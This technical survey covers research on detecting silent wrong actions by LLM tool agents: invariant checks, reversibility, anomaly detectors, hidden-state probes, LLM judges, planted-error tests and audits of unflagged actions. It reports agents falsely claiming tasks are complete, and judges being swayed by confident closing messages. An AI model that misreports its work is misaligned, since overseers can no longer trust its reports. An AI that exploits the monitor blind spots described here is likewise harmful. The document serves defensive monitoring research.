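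The airline should expect a similar gap. A rule that the returned reference must match the requested one would catch a lookup of RX4T7L that returned PL9C2W. But if the tool swapped the dates of the two flights, both dates would look normal and no learned rule would flag the error.

### Proving that a result is wrong, then withholding it

Some wrong results look normal until someone sends the same service another query. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi built SilentGuard around this idea in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026). They first tested 15 public research databases and found that 10 ignored at least one misnamed filter without reporting an error. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 when the right answer was 4,225.

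SilentGuard's main test checks that the number of items that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings and the agent asks how many are refundable. The harness sends two more queries, one for bookings that are not refundable and one for all bookings.

| How the service behaves | Refundable | Not refundable | All | Do the first two add up to the third? |
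|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 25 | 15 | 40 | yes |
| Ignores the fare filter | 40 | 40 | 40 | no, 80 |
| Counts partly refundable fares as refundable | 30 | 10 | 40 | yes, though 30 is wrong |

If a request has several conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one. A failed result gets one more try. If it fails again, the harness removes the number from the response and tells the agent that it may query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. It then rejects any count that hasn't passed the test. After two rejections, it gives the "cannot be determined" answer itself.

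Dip and colleagues compared this with gentler responses to the same evidence. Seven open models answered 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 records while the service had one of six silent faults. The last column gives results when the service had no fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
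| Attached a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Attached a warning and permitted "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, because agents noticed it but still gave the number. In a run with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Letting agents abstain helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding kept that share at or below 4% for every model.

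SilentGuard prevents wrong answers by abstaining, but it doesn't recover the right ones. The number of correct answers fell because the harness also withheld some counts that faults had left intact. The tradeoff depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of calls were faulty, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong, while one with SilentGuard would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong.

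Withholding an answer requires good evidence. Dip and colleagues also had a separate model judge each result. Without the extra queries, about 71% of answers were wrong whether the harness enforced the judge's verdict or passed it on as advice. With the extra queries, 71.2% were still wrong when the verdict was passed on as advice, but 6.1% were wrong when the harness enforced it. The learned rules from *Outcome Monitors* fired on only 3.5% of the faulty runs, because a wrong count still looks like an ordinary number.

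Newer models need the protection too. Without a guard, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs. Sol had the highest rate, which was worse than the average open model's. Withholding cut the rate to 1.4% or less for all three. A warning with permission to abstain cut Sol's rate to 2.3% but left Terra's at 35.9% and Luna's at 45.1%. When the three models had to run the identity test themselves, they gave few wrong answers but got only 20.4% right on tasks with no fault, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

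An agent can recover when the harness can report what was wrong with its request. On nine real databases, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. With the checks in place, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The harness compared each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejected the misnamed filter, and the agent then rewrote the query. This comparison did equally well alone, so the identity contributed little.

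The 1.7% applies to faults that the identity can mostly expose. On six new kinds of fault, written after the design was final, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors came from services that were wrong in a consistent way, like the one that counts partly refundable fares. A version that tried to repair the count returned 79 correct answers on these faults, up from 41, but it also returned 102 wrong ones and marked 49 of them as verified.

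These experiments concern lookups. Dip and colleagues list a similar test for writes, where a read after the write must return the new value, but they didn't try it. The result for warnings probably carries over to some degree. If a lookup of the customer's bookings fails an exact check, the harness shouldn't let the agent use that lookup to decide whether to cancel a flight.

### How long a mistake can be undone

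The harness can withhold a number before anyone uses it, but once a write has run, an alarm is useful only if it arrives while someone can still repair the damage.

| When the airline discovers the wrong cancellation | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | Restore Friday's booking, if nobody has taken the seat |
| After selling the seat | Offer another flight |
| After Friday's flight has left | Pay compensation |

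Suppose the airline holds a released seat for ten minutes. A check that runs right after each cancellation can save the booking, but an overnight check with the same recall runs too late. The airline can save more bookings by checking sooner or by delaying the permanent step, as Railway did when it gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion.

Without an automatic check, a wrong action goes undetected until somebody notices it. Wu reports that thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks on the personal assistant prevented none of its new kinds of silent failure, though they stopped 87% of them from recurring. The most effective way to detect the failures was to have a person read the output.

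*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the exact state before an action. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup alone is therefore not enough. A refund to the wrong customer fails the second condition, because getting the money back requires help from that customer or their bank. An email to the wrong address fails the third, even if the agent deletes the sent copy.

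When exact restoration is impossible, the operator may be able to compensate for the damage, for example by booking a seat on another flight. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensation is impossible or would cost too much. By that standard, cancelling a booking is reversible when the plane is half empty, but may not be when it was the last seat that would get the passenger to a wedding on time.

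Where to put a check can depend on these differences. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes labelling each tool by its effect, which separates writes that can be corrected later from irreversible ones. An outcome check may be enough for a changed meal preference, but it comes too late for a bank transfer, so the harness has to rely on checks before the call. Althoubi likewise argues that an agent editing code can recover from an unnecessary refusal, but perhaps not from a silent wrong write.

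A single reversibility label for a tool can be too coarse, since the same call may be easy to undo in one situation and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi found that the usual way to reverse a Git commit doesn't restore everything if the commit completed a merge. They put 115 of the 203 tools they rated as more than harmless in the least reversible class, but these ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings from the full list with AI help, agreed with about half, and judged most of the other tools harder to undo than their draft ratings indicated.

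The repair is also a write, and it can go wrong in the same way as the original action. In one experiment, an agent created a database table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the other person's work. That repair would have passed a comparison with the "before" snapshot. Restoring a whole file from a backup also erased later edits. A more careful method merged the old version with the later changes. It preserved edits made in different paragraphs, and when two edits overlapped, it stopped so that somebody could decide which one to keep.

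## Looking for unusual behaviour

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like from earlier calls or trajectories and flags whatever differs. Unlike an outcome check, it doesn't require anyone to specify what should have happened. It could therefore catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only if wrong actions look different from right ones.

### What the detector compares

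Four kinds of comparison could run on the call that cancels Friday's flight instead of Thursday's.

| What the detector compares | What would raise an alarm | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| One argument with its usual range | A $4,800 refund when most are under $600 | A normal booking reference |
| One call with the task | A cancellation during a conversation about baggage | A cancellation during a conversation about cancelling |
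| A sequence with past sequences | Cancelling before looking up any booking | A lookup, then a cancellation |
| Activity across many runs | 300 cancellations in an hour that usually has 40 | One more cancellation |

Wrongly cancelling a customer's Friday flight raises no alarm, because the agent often cancels that flight correctly for other customers. Wrong amounts can look ordinary too. Suppose refunds average $240 with a standard deviation of $120, and the detector flags any refund above $600, which is three standard deviations above the average. If an agent refunds two travellers when only one is cancelling, it sends $480 instead of $240, and the detector doesn't flag the refund because it is below $600.

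An unusual action can also be right. If a company calls off a conference, its travel manager might ask the agent to cancel 60 bookings in one conversation. The number of calls, the length of the trajectory and the hourly total would all be far outside the normal range, and every cancellation would be correct.

Comparing activity across runs won't identify one wrong cancellation, but it might reveal a repeated error. If a model update made the agent misread many requests like this one, the airline could see a rise in customers rebooking a flight within an hour of the agent cancelling it.

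### Matching a plan to its task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tests three ways to tell normal plans from faulty ones. All three start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The first method averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and looked for averages that stood apart from the rest. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

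```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Flagging every plan in this test would have scored about 0.63, so 0.69 is a poor result. Averaging hides the error because one absurd step among nine sensible ones contributes only a tenth of the average.

The second method trained the embeddings so that each task was close to its own plan and far from other tasks' plans. F1 rose to about 0.82, but this method ignored the order of the steps.

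The final model also processes the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from those numbers. Because it was trained only on normal plans, a poor reconstruction suggests an abnormal plan. With both parts, F1 was 0.88 on one collection of plans and 0.94 on the other. Across both collections, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.91.

The test set contained 5,822 trajectories, of which 1,000 were normal. GPT-5 created 836 of the faulty ones by inserting one to three bad steps into a normal plan. In one example, it added "Search for new applications to download" to a telecom task about roaming charges and a phone upgrade. The Friday cancellation isn't out of place in this way, because swapping PL9C2W for RX4T7L leaves the same steps in the same order and would probably hardly change the plan's embedding.

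The other faulty trajectories came from a security benchmark (3,802) and from logs of failures in multi-agent systems (184). Recall was 0.86 on the first and 0.92 on the second, but neither source included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1.00.

Gemini Flash 1.5, a language model acting as judge, did slightly better on the altered plans, with an F1 of 0.95. It took about 600 milliseconds per plan, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard. A general-purpose judge probably did so well here because a misplaced step is visible to anyone who reads the plan.

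### Learning from planted errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a detector on both normal runs and examples of errors, and wanted it to identify the first wrong step. To create the errors, they took successful runs from 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments. They changed one step in each run, usually near the middle, and had a language model continue as if the agent had made that mistake. Because they chose which step to change, they knew exactly where the error was.

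Each of the 31,742 altered trajectories is paired with its original, making 63,484 in total. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labelled error type 96.2% of the time and the labelled location 94.5%.

The planted errors fall into three types, each making up about a third, and not all of them are valid-but-wrong actions.

| Type | What the altered run contains | Is it a valid-but-wrong action? |
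|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Faulty reasoning followed by a call that runs | Yes, if the call isn't what the task needed |
| Task failure | A wrong tool or invalid argument | Only if the call still passes the standard checks |
| Process inefficiency | Loops and detours that don't change the result | No, it only wastes work |
| Unwarranted continuation | Carrying on when the task has become impossible | Yes, if the agent makes a write it should have refused |
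| Unwarranted continuation | Carrying on after the task is finished | Yes, if it repeats a write such as a refund; otherwise it wastes work |

The detector, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters, reached a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for normal and faulty runs) of 81.8%. The same model scored 70.4% without fine-tuning. The macro-F1 covers all three types, so it partly reflects how well the detector spots loops that an airline might not care about. The score for wrong writes alone could be higher or lower.

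Locating the error was harder than detecting that there was one. The trained model named the right step and described it acceptably 53.75% of the time, up from 5.5% before training. When Liu and colleagues left the physical-environment tasks out of the training data, detection on those tasks hardly changed, but the localisation score was 38.3%, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on them.

They required a description because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found an even larger effect in τ-bench's customer-service runs. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step agreed with the label 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 contained a write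 after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, so for the others the label only marked where the agent stopped. An operator who wants to know which call to reverse should compare a localisation score with that of a simple rule, such as always naming the last step.

### Sorting finished runs by their wording

In the τ²-bench data, about 6% of runs were false successes, meaning the agent wrongly reported the task as done. Advani trained simple text classifiers to tell these runs from real successes. The classifiers count words and word pairs, weight rarer ones more heavily, and learn which tend to appear in false successes. On tasks that weren't in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

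The classifier can rank runs for a person to read. When it flagged the top 10%, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that about 7% of the test runs were false successes. Per 1,000 runs, the result would be roughly:

| | False successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 |

Reading 100 conversations would identify 50 customers whose problem is still unsolved, which seems worth the effort. But the classifier works only on finished runs, so it can't stop a wrong write. The failures it was trained on also all had a confident closing message, so its training didn't cover wrong writes in runs where the agent admitted a failure.

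The higher AppWorld result, 0.95, comes from a different task, in which the classifier read the sequence of calls to the apps and separated false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. An operator already knows about the admitted failures and needs to tell false successes from real ones. The test did not measure this because it included no real successes.

### Why confident closing messages mislead judges

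Advani also gave the τ²-bench runs to five language models and asked each whether the agent had completed the task. Advani tried five styles of prompt and another that included the full task specification. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A false success ends the same way as a real one, with a sentence such as "your refund has been processed". Advani compared failed runs in which the agent used confident language with failed runs in which it admitted failure. Three judges gave the confident runs failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups had failed, so the judges were apparently treating the agent's claim as evidence.

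The closing message can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing it raised Claude's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55. Even when Advani removed everything the agent had said and left only the customer's requests, the calls and their results, no judge scored above 0.61. The judges also struggled to tell from the calls whether the final records were right.

A better procedure might help. In *Gecko*, for example, the judge writes a checklist before it reads the agent's calls. It recognised most failures, though on different tasks.

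Two of the comparisons between judges and classifiers are less informative than they look.

- **Flagging 10% of runs.** The best judge caught only 13% of false successes at this rate, against the classifier's 72%. But nearly half the runs in the judge's test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, and there the classifier still leads by 0.83 to 0.64.
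- **AppWorld.** The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54. All the runs in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

### When the score reflects the task

A detector can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. Suppose the airline's agent attempts a simple cancellation ten times and fails once, then attempts a complicated rebooking ten times and fails nine times. A detector that gives every cancellation a score of 0.1 and every rebooking a score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But all ten attempts at each task get the same score, so the AUROC within either task is 0.5 and the airline can't use the detector to find which rebookings went wrong.

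*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain results on real benchmarks. The paper scores each τ²-bench run by how often the same agent failed its other attempts at the task. This score uses no information from the run itself, yet its median AUROC for predicting failure was 0.855, about as high as that of Advani's text classifier for false success.

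Advani's test used no task in both the training and test data, so the classifier couldn't memorise individual tasks. It could still have learned that some kinds of request go wrong more often. Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task would remove that clue and show how much of the 0.83 score remains.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a detector that compares sequences. It turns past runs into a map of which activity follows which, then uses an agent's path through the map to predict failure. Its AUROC was up to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and matched its published result on coding tasks, about 0.80 for complete runs. After the agent's first turn, the AUROC was 0.57 across tasks and 0.51 within a task.

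Within a task, a detector has more evidence to use as a run goes on. For one group of older models on coding tasks, a detector's within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Stronger models seem harder to monitor this way. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but a detector that works well on a weak agent may be of little use on a stronger one.

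### When normal changes

A detector learns what is normal from its training data, so it can make mistakes when the tasks change. When Advani trained text classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Much of what they had learned was specific vocabulary, such as tool names. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83 but made a more complex one worse. Changing the agent's model mattered less, with classifiers averaging about 0.9 when tested on a model absent from their training data.

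Detectors that learn only from healthy runs can be more fragile. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that track the text, token probabilities and tool use at each step. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model and moved to a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.53 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model brought its AUROC to 0.89.

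Dubey had injected most of the failures in those experiments. In 30 runs where any failures occurred naturally, the monitors caught one of three invented figures and flagged 36% of the healthy runs. PL9C2W in place of RX4T7L is a wrong value in the right form, and Dubey concludes that such values can't be detected from this kind of data without an outside reference.

Code did better than the monitor when code could supply the reference. For tasks that ended in a total, Dubey wrote a check that recalculated the total from the tool results the agent had received. The check caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised 11 false alarms.

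### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to predict something about the model's behaviour. Probes appeal to operators because they need no extra model calls and can run before the agent acts. What a probe detects depends on what its training labels recorded.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on two open models to predict whether the next step needed a tool. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The GPT-OSS probe flagged about 75% of the steps where the model failed to make a needed call. Such a probe could help catch a refund that the agent promised but never issued. However, it also wrongly predicted that a tool was needed on 23% of the steps that didn't need one.

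A second probe predicted whether the next call was low, medium or high risk, with about 90% accuracy for GPT-OSS. But 89% of those calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would have been almost as accurate. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. Neither probe predicts whether a call is correct. If an agent cancels Friday's flight instead of Thursday's, the probes' predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both actions need a tool and carry the same risk.

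Two other papers from May 2026 have a similar scope. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, probes predicted whether a model needed a tool to answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* shows that a model's internal activity also reveals whether it is about to call a tool.

Later studies trained probes to predict correctness directly. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on single-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and left the least accurate models out of the probe analysis. For most of the rest, the probes detected wrong calls with an AUROC above 0.80, and the figure was higher for the largest models. Probes trained on some types of error also worked on others, which suggests they had learned something more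 general than the signs of one type of error.

False alarms are still a problem. To catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes had to flag about 34% of correct calls from models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% from models with about eight billion. If 50 of 1,000 calls were wrong, the probes for the larger models would catch 45 and raise about 320 false alarms. The wrong calls also include those with bad formatting or wrong types, which a schema check would catch anyway. Wrong values made up roughly 40% to 55% of the largest models' errors.

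Results were weaker on longer tasks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested three open models on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. In ordinary runs, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70. The average entropy of the call's tokens, a measure of how unsure the model was while writing them, reached 0.72 to 0.80, although the differences were not statistically significant. The probes may have scored lower than those trained by Yeats and colleagues because they read the model's state before it wrote the call. Yeats and colleagues' probes read it at the end of the call, when the chosen booking reference would already be part of the input.

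Internal activity can also be used to detect anomalies without any examples of failure. Naagarajan and Streif recorded a Llama model's activity at each step of its successful τ-bench runs, then measured how far the activity at each step of a new run was from the average. They scored each run by its most unusual step.

| Score | AUROC for detecting a failed run |
|---|---|
| Distance of internal activity from successful runs | 0.79 |
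| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Judgement of a separate language model | 0.43 |

Internal activity gave the best score, but counting steps came fairly close. Most of the failures were runs in which the agent gave up, so the table gives little evidence about wrong writes. On failures with no tool error, the AUROC for internal activity fell to 0.62. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of the alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% did.

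A company that runs an open model on its own computers can record these numbers. A company that uses a closed model through the provider's API normally can't, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the probe.

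## Measuring what a detector misses

An operator can check each alarm a detector raises, but a missed error raises no alarm. The operator can estimate how many errors the detector misses by planting known errors, auditing a random sample of unflagged actions, or comparing the findings of two detectors.

### Planting errors in correct calls

This test turns correct calls into wrong ones, so the tester knows the right verdict in advance.

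1. Collect logged writes that somebody has confirmed were right, with the conversation and the records as they stood before each call.
2. Change one thing in each call.
3. Run the schema check, the allow-list and the encoded policy on the altered call, and discard it if any of them blocks it. Confirm as well that the altered call really is wrong.
4. Load the saved records into a copy of the system and run the detector there, so that no customer loses a booking.
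5. Run the detector on the untouched call in the same way.
6. Report recall for each kind of change, and the false-alarm rate on the untouched calls.

| What changes | Correct call | Altered call |
|---|---|---|
| Target | `cancel_booking("RX4T7L")` | `cancel_booking("PL9C2W")` |
| Amount | `issue_refund("RX4T7L", 240)` | `issue_refund("RX4T7L", 480)` |
| Date | `change_flight("RX4T7L", "2026-12-12")` | `change_flight("RX4T7L", "2026-12-13")` |
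| Tool | `change_flight("RX4T7L", "2026-12-12")` | `cancel_booking("RX4T7L")` |
| Order | Look up the fare, then refund it | Refund the fare, then look it up |

The calls stored as correct answers need checking too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) audited the stored answers to 945 simulated tasks and found that 360 contradicted their requests.

If the detector also reads what happened after the call, the tester has to replay the rest of the run. Otherwise the altered call would cancel PL9C2W but the recorded result would still confirm that RX4T7L was cancelled, and the detector could flag that mismatch without recognizing the mistaken cancellation. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) avoided this by making one edit to a correct run and replaying the edited calls in a fresh copy of a simulated support desk.

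The same experiment shows why step 5 matters. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of planted fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text for a faulty run as for its correct original. Its recall on those faults was still 34% to 76%, because it also flagged many of the originals. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of originals flagged from the share of altered runs flagged, which gives zero for these four kinds of fault. A smaller model had a recall of 99% but also flagged all 100 correct runs.

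In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used the same subtraction on 637 pairs of altered and unaltered runs by a personal assistant. Sauron is their own system.

| Verifier | Altered runs flagged | Unaltered runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 points |
| Autorubric, given the full trajectory | 84% | 13% | 71 points |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 36 points |
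| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Autorubric, given only the final response | 51% | 68% | -17 points |

An average like this can hide a detector's strengths and gaps. Archipelago, which compares the records before and after a run, looks nearly useless on average, but its difference was 100 points on writes that had silently failed. On those faults, Autorubric, given the full trajectory, flagged unaltered runs more often than altered ones.

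The choice of alterations can also make a detector's recall look too high. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs by hand to test the programs that grade the two benchmarks. The programs rejected every planted omission and wrong value. But AppWorld's tests passed a duplicate write in all six tasks where Abrich tried one, and WorkArena's form verifier, when called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. If Abrich had planted only wrong values, measured recall would have been 100%. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) chooses alterations from a library according to the type of value. This method makes it easy to plant thousands of errors, but the library still has to include extra writes.

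### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The person planting the errors may choose ones that the detector was built to catch. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a detector found all 50 planted failures, but calls this recall "by construction" because the planted faults withheld exactly the tools that the detector's rules look for. Althoubi tried to avoid this problem by confirming each invalid shell command with separate tests. But the detector runs the same tests for missing programs and bad syntax, so its 100% recall on those errors was guaranteed. It is better for someone who hasn't seen the rules to write the faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their monitor this way, and its recall fell well below its benchmark result.

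Planting a failure can also leave traces in the text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether methods could identify the turn where a run first went wrong. A simple classifier that read the words of one turn at a time was right on 65.7% of planted failures and 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read everything up to that turn, was right on 48.1% of planted failures and 54.5% of natural ones. Both methods scored 50.3% overall because the test set contained 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. A much larger share of natural failures would have put GPT-4.1 clearly ahead, and a much larger share of planted ones would have favored the classifier.

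Some of that gap may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures in the test set were planted and most of the failures in tool-using tasks were natural. Within the tool-using tasks, the classifier's advantage on planted failures shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the smaller advantage could have been due to chance. Xu and Gao found clearer evidence in one collection of game-playing runs, where the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

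Natural errors may also differ in kind from planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data pipelines with ten real incidents and finds that the two sets share no fault families. The real faults were almost all logic mistakes that raised no error. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, so planted errors may still be useful for comparing detectors even when the recall measured on them doesn't hold for natural ones.

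Planted errors can look different from the errors a model makes on its own, even when both are given the same name. In Mohammadi's support desk, a judge that checked every step flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. When a model ran the desk, 13 of its 60 runs stopped early, and the judge flagged only 6 of them. The 7 it missed each ended with a reply that read like a resolution, which none of the planted ones did.

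Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, propose five conditions that planted errors should meet before anyone treats the results as evidence:

- the fault matches a documented kind of failure
- no simple rule can find it from traces of the planting
- altered and unaltered runs are otherwise alike
- the labels don't depend on the detector
- people have confirmed that the fault is real

Their own planted data did not meet all the conditions. In one set, every altered step broke a pattern that the unaltered runs always followed, so a simple rule found all the altered steps. A revised set removed this difference, but the evidence on the first three conditions was inconclusive, and human reviewers had not yet validated either set.

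When a tool returns a false result, the evidence available to the detector depends on what the agent looks up next. If the agent reads the record that contradicts the false result, the detector can use it, but otherwise the detector may have no evidence of the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same planted fault led to very different evidence from run to run, so it recommends reporting how many runs contained the contradicting evidence in time.

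### Holding out tasks and domains

Anyone who uses planted errors to train a detector or choose its threshold needs to test it on different tasks. A random split of the calls could put an altered call in the training data and its original in the test data, or separate two attempts at the same task. The detector could then score well by recognising the task, so all versions of a task should go on the same side of the split.

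Holding out a whole domain is a stricter test. The airline could develop a detector on cancellations and test it on loyalty accounts, which have different tools and vocabulary. Advani's text classifiers lost much of their accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks. Holding out a kind of error, such as wrong amounts, shows whether the detector can find kinds of mistakes it wasn't trained on.

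None of these splits removes the traces left by planting errors. Xu and Gao's classifier was tested on tasks that were not in its training data, but the planted errors in those tasks had the same give-away words as the ones it was trained on. A final test should therefore include natural errors, even if there are only a few.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports one such test, on a classifier that decides whether to block a coding agent's actions. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The two miss rates concern different kinds of action, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of using synthetic cases instead of real ones. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere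 from roughly 9% to 30%.

The true rate could be even higher. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose what it reads, which makes the set a weaker test than one held out from development.

### Auditing the actions nobody flagged

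An audit of unflagged actions measures the errors an agent really makes. A person takes a random sample of these actions and compares each with the original request and the records as they were at the time. The sample should include whole conversations as well as calls, so it covers omissions.

Suppose the detector left 10,000 actions unflagged, and an auditor examines 300 of them and finds no errors. If a share *p* of the unflagged actions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

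```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994
```

The upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, which allows up to about 100 errors among the 10,000. If the detector caught 100 real errors, its recall could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 with no errors.

The same uncertainty applies to false alarms. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised none in 100 correct runs, but the two-sided 95% interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be from 55% to 100%.

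*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that connects the error rate among unflagged items with recall:

```
error rate left = overall error rate × (1 - recall) / (1 - share flagged)
```

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cancellations are wrong, and a detector with 80% recall flags 135 of the 1,000. It misses 10 of the wrong ones, so the error rate among the 865 unflagged cancellations is about 1.2%. A low error rate among unflagged actions may mean only that errors were rare to begin with. If 5 of the 1,000 cancellations were wrong, a detector that caught none of them would leave an error rate of about 0.5%.

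Auditors also make mistakes, even when they agree. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's runs, judging them only against descriptions of the tasks, and all agreed on 91. An automatic check that used the real tool results disagreed with the majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. The tool results supported the automatic check in 16 of those 18 cases and the people in none. An auditor who sees only that the agent politely cancelled a flight would have the same problem.

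### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists use capture–recapture to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch already have a mark. The alarms from two detectors can serve as the two catches, once somebody has confirmed which alarms are real errors.

Suppose detector A finds 60 errors, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found half of A's errors, so if the detectors work independently, B probably finds about half of all errors. Its 50 finds then imply a total of 100:

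```
estimated total  = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100
found by either  = 60 + 50 - 30 = 80
missed by both   = 100 - 80     = 20
```

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the method for two inspectors looking for defects in products. Here too, the method assumes that the inspectors' finds are independent of each other.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. The airline's agent might also have made 100 wrong-day cancellations that neither detector can catch, because neither reads the customer's request. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, and the formula would still give 100, although the true total would be 200.

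*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides real counts for testing the formula. Two different models reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors.

| | Estimate from the formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 102 | 150 |
| Missed by both reviewers | 17 | 65 |

One reviewer found 56 errors and the other found 64, including 35 that both found. If the reviewers had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common. The extra overlap makes each reviewer look more thorough than it was, so the formula's estimate of the errors both missed is only about a quarter of the true number. The counts are approximate because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

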